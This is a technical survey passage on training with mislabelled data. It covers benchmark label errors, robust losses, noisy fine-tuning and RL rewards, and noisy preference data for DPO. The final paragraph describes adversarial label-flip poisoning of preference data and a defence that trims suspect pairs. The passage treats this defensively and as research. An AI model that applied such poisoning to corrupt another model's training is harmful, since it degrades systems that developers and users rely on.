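Wrong labels also affect the test sets that researchers use to compare methods. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten common datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five people checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five people agreed with it, and about half of the checked labels were wrong by this standard.

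The average label error rate was 3.3%. The rate was 0.5% in CIFAR-10, 5.8% in the ImageNet validation set and 5.9% in CIFAR-100. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. At least 585 of the 10,000 test labels in CIFAR-100 are wrong, while a difference of one percentage point between two methods amounts to only 100 test images.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled photos, larger models predicted the wrong labels more often and the corrected ones less often, so a noisy test set can favour a model for reproducing systematic mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if the share of mislabelled photos in the ImageNet test data rose by six percentage points, the small network ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

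### Robust losses against cross-entropy

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* provides one of the more careful recent comparisons of losses, tuning the penalty on large weights separately for each loss and averaging three runs. The table gives accuracies on the standard test sets after training with no added label errors or with uniform label noise. The unhinged loss is the one convex symmetric loss mentioned earlier, and α-MAE combines it with absolute error.

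| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | 40% noise | 80% noise | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5 | 69.7 | 32.6 | 77.3 | 47.8 | 14.7 |
| Absolute error | 88.8 | 84.3 | 47.9 | 16.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 93.5 | 74.3 | 39.9 | 61.4 | 56.4 | 21.5 |
| Unhinged | 93.0 | 86.2 | 50.5 | 74.7 | 59.9 | 21.0 |
| α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 29.9 |

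Absolute error is far better than cross-entropy under label noise with ten classes, but it hardly learns even from clean labels with 100. The likely reason is the small initial gradients described earlier, which are about ten times smaller with 100 classes than with ten.

Absolute error, the unhinged loss and α-MAE are all symmetric, so the theorem on uniform noise gives them the same protection. Their accuracies on clean CIFAR-100 are 16.7%, 74.7% and 74.0%, respectively. The theorem describes the best possible network under each loss, while these differences come from the networks that training finds. The unhinged loss and α-MAE also need an extra step that rescales the network's scores, so the comparison is not purely between losses.

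Robust losses can lose their advantage when label errors follow a pattern. When 40% of CIFAR-100 labels were moved to similar classes, cross-entropy reached 45.5% accuracy, slightly more than any robust loss in the study. But this result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. These runs lowered the rate gradually. In a second set of runs, the rate stayed constant for 95% of training and was then divided by ten. Cross-entropy rose to 49.1%, while the unhinged loss rose from 42.6% to 64.8%. Large steps may keep a network from memorising individual labels until late in training, although the study did not test this explanation.

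Results also vary between studies. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* trained the same type of eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 as the other study. With 60% uniform noise, generalised cross-entropy reached 68.2% accuracy in this paper and 56.3% in the other study. With 80% noise, it reached 26.3% in this paper and 39.9% in the other study. These gaps between studies are larger than the differences between the best robust losses within either study.

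The same paper lets readers compare kinds of noise at similar error rates. BQF, one of its new losses, includes comparisons of the given label's probability with that of each other class.

| Training labels | Wrong | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | BQF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 40% | 58.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10N, Worst | 40% | 61.8 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform noise | 40% | 40.0 | 57.5 | 64.6 |
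| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 49.7 | 51.6 | 59.8 |
| Clothing1M | about 38% | 68.0 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

BQF improves on cross-entropy by about 30 points on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, 20 with human labelling errors and only 2 on Clothing1M. The Clothing1M network was pretrained on ImageNet, which may have left less for a robust loss to improve. Still, an analyst with naturally mislabelled data should not expect gains as large as those seen with artificial noise.

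Cross-entropy reached 61.8% on the Worst labels in this study and 77.7% in the study by Wei and colleagues. The 16-point gain came from their larger network and different training procedure, since the loss was the same.

Tuning also affects accuracy. With 40% patterned noise on CIFAR-10, BQF reached 81.1% with its shared settings and 84.2% with settings chosen for that kind of task. This gain is more than twice BQF's lead over the best earlier loss. An analyst who has only noisy labels may not know which pattern to tune for, and has no correctly labelled data on which to compare settings. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) finds similar problems in research on algorithms that detect wrong labels, where most studies compare a new method with only one or two others and tune them unevenly.

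### Early stopping, sample selection and pretrained features

A robust loss does not prevent memorisation. In several noisy CIFAR-100 settings in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, the accuracy of networks trained with generalised cross-entropy rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. Where it fell, stopping training earlier would have given higher accuracy.

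The largest gains come from methods that combine several techniques. In the next table, the first four rows are from Wei and colleagues, and the last two are from Zhu and colleagues, who took the ProMix figures from a public leaderboard.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3 | 57.9 |
| PES (early stopping, then suspect photos as unlabelled) | 92.7 | 70.4 |
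| DivideMix | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| ProMix | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 95.7 | 83.2 |

Sample selection on its own, as in Co-teaching+, moderately improves accuracy when labels are noisy but lowers it when they are clean. On clean CIFAR-100, Co-teaching+ reached 71.0% and cross-entropy 76.7%, probably because Co-teaching+ discards correct but difficult photos. PES and DivideMix keep the photos with suspect labels and ignore only the labels. Since both methods have several parts, one cannot tell from these results how much early stopping or selection contributes.

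The last method has no step for handling label noise. DINOv2 is an image network trained on a large collection of photos without labels. Zhu and colleagues kept its weights fixed, fitted an ordinary logistic regression to its outputs, and chose the settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels. The wrong labels cannot damage the features because the weights are fixed, and a linear classifier has little capacity to memorise those labels. A linear classifier on raw pixels was also robust to noise but inaccurate, so most of the accuracy comes from DINOv2. The other methods did not have DINOv2's additional training photos, so the comparison with them is uneven.

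This experiment also comes unusually close to testing a theorem on real data. According to the theory of Zhu and colleagues, some error is unavoidable wherever noise changes the most likely label. They estimate that this happens for at most about 4% of photos with the Worst labels. The classifier's accuracy was 3 points lower with these labels than with the majority vote, which is consistent with the estimate. However, the estimate relies on the same DINOv2 features as the classifier, so it is not an independent check.

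### Language models trained on wrong answers

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on a specific task. This usually changes the model's internal features, so a fine-tuned model may not be as robust as a classifier trained on pretrained features. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, replacing 20% to 40% of the target answers with wrong ones. The table gives the accuracy for sentiment classification and the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, for question answering.

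| Model and task | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentiment | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2, sentiment | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2, sentiment | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2, questions | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama-2, questions | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

The sentiment task has two classes, so with unlimited data, random flips below 50% would leave the most likely label correct. The large drops at 40% must therefore come from limited data or from the training procedure. Llama-2 did better when trained on 30% wrong sentiment labels than on clean ones, and its question answering was better when trained on 40% wrong answers than on 30%. These reversals suggest that results vary widely by chance between runs, so the individual figures are not reliable. Typing and grammar errors in the inputs had little effect, which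 fits the older finding that networks tolerate corrupted inputs better than corrupted outputs.

Systematically wrong answers may do more damage than random ones. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on partly incorrect data and reports that accuracy and safety fell sharply when only 10% of the data was wrong. Subtle errors were especially harmful. The fall was measured against GPT-4o before fine-tuning, which was nearly perfect on these tasks, so it includes any harm from the fine-tuning itself.

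In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer matches a recorded one. Some earlier studies had concluded that the recorded answers hardly need to be correct. In one, a model trained on supposedly 100% wrong answers scored on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, within 5% of the same model trained on clean data.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those answers and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format. After removing these problems, they trained a model on the remaining 12,769. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than with clean data, and no better than when they rewarded the model only for formatting its answer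 correctly. Training with random numbers as answers made the model worse than it had been before training.

When half of the answers were wrong, five newer training algorithms did no better than the basic one, and even the best was more than 3% below training on clean data. One of the five is a form of forward correction, which assumes that errors occur at the same rate for all questions. In this dataset, the wrong answers came from the model itself, so the errors depended on the question and often matched mistakes the model already tended to make.

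Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human labeling errors on models that translate questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples from a widely used dataset by hand and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the original labels gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This comparison is particularly informative because only the labels changed.

### Contaminated preference data

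Developers also train language models on human preferences. An annotator chooses the better of two responses to a prompt. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model assigns a probability f to the recorded choice, and training minimises −log f. To calculate f, DPO measures how much more likely each response is under the model than under a fixed reference model, takes the difference between the two measurements and converts it into a probability with the logistic function.

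DPO is therefore cross-entropy with two classes, and a wrong preference is a flipped label. As before, the pull is 1 − f, which does not fall when the model gives the annotator's choice a very low probability. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that neither DPO nor any of four common variants, two of which were designed to be robust, is redescending.

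Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, is based on the density power divergence, here with the parameter γ in place of β. The loss for one pair is

γf^(1+γ) − (1+γ)f^γ,

and its pull is proportional to f^γ(1 − f)². With γ = 2, their default, the pull at f = 0.01 is about 640 times smaller than at f = 0.5, while DPO's pull nearly doubles. They prove that the influence of a flipped pair goes to zero as the model's disagreement with it grows, provided that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded.

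To handle more than a tiny share of flipped pairs, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the correct model gives those pairs a probability close to zero. This is reasonable if one response is clearly better. But if annotators would choose the first response 60% of the time, the correct model gives the opposite choice a probability of 0.4. The assumption therefore fails for pairs whose responses are almost equally preferred, where mistakes are probably most common.

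A simpler reason to expect Hölder-DPO to withstand random flips is that its loss is symmetric when γ = 2. The loss is then 2f³ − 3f², and its values for the two possible labels always add up to −1. Symmetric losses tolerate uniform flips below 50%. But like absolute error, this loss pushes predictions towards certainty, which conflicts with the aim of recovering the distribution of clean preferences.

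The experiments added exactly this kind of noise. In the first, Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews using 10,000 pairs of responses. They had removed pairs whose responses were nearly equal in quality, which makes their assumption more plausible. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than the other methods at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. In the second experiment, they trained two larger models on multilingual conversations with 40% of the preferences flipped. The next table gives the share of prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one annotators had chosen in the dataset.

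| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| R-DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of flipped pairs without any clean data. The estimate is about 25% for Anthropic HH, a widely used set of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. Removing the suspect pairs improved every method tested, and plain DPO trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

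The 25% figure is uncertain because the estimate depends on γ. In the film-review experiment with 40% flips, the estimate was 24% for γ = 2, 41% for γ = 6 and 44% for γ = 8. Also, in many of the removed HH pairs, both responses to a harmful request gave the information, so neither choice was clearly right. Such pairs may be unhelpful for training without being mislabelled.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that in preference data, unlike in ordinary classification, noise with different error rates for the two labels is equivalent to noise with equal rates, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Flips that depend on the content of the pair remain a problem. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses them by fitting a second model that predicts how likely each pair is to be flipped. Its loss has the same minimiser on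 noisy data as the original loss has on clean data, but only if the second model is correct. Loss correction has the same limitation.

An attacker could also choose which preferences to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives each pair a score proportional to the distance between the features of its two responses, and removes the K pairs with the highest scores. A flip only reverses the sign of the feature difference, so the attacker cannot change the score. The removed pairs resemble leverage points. Unlike least trimmed squares, the method selects them without using the residuals, so it also removes correct pairs. Its error bound therefore has one term for the harm from trimming clean data and another for the flips that remain.
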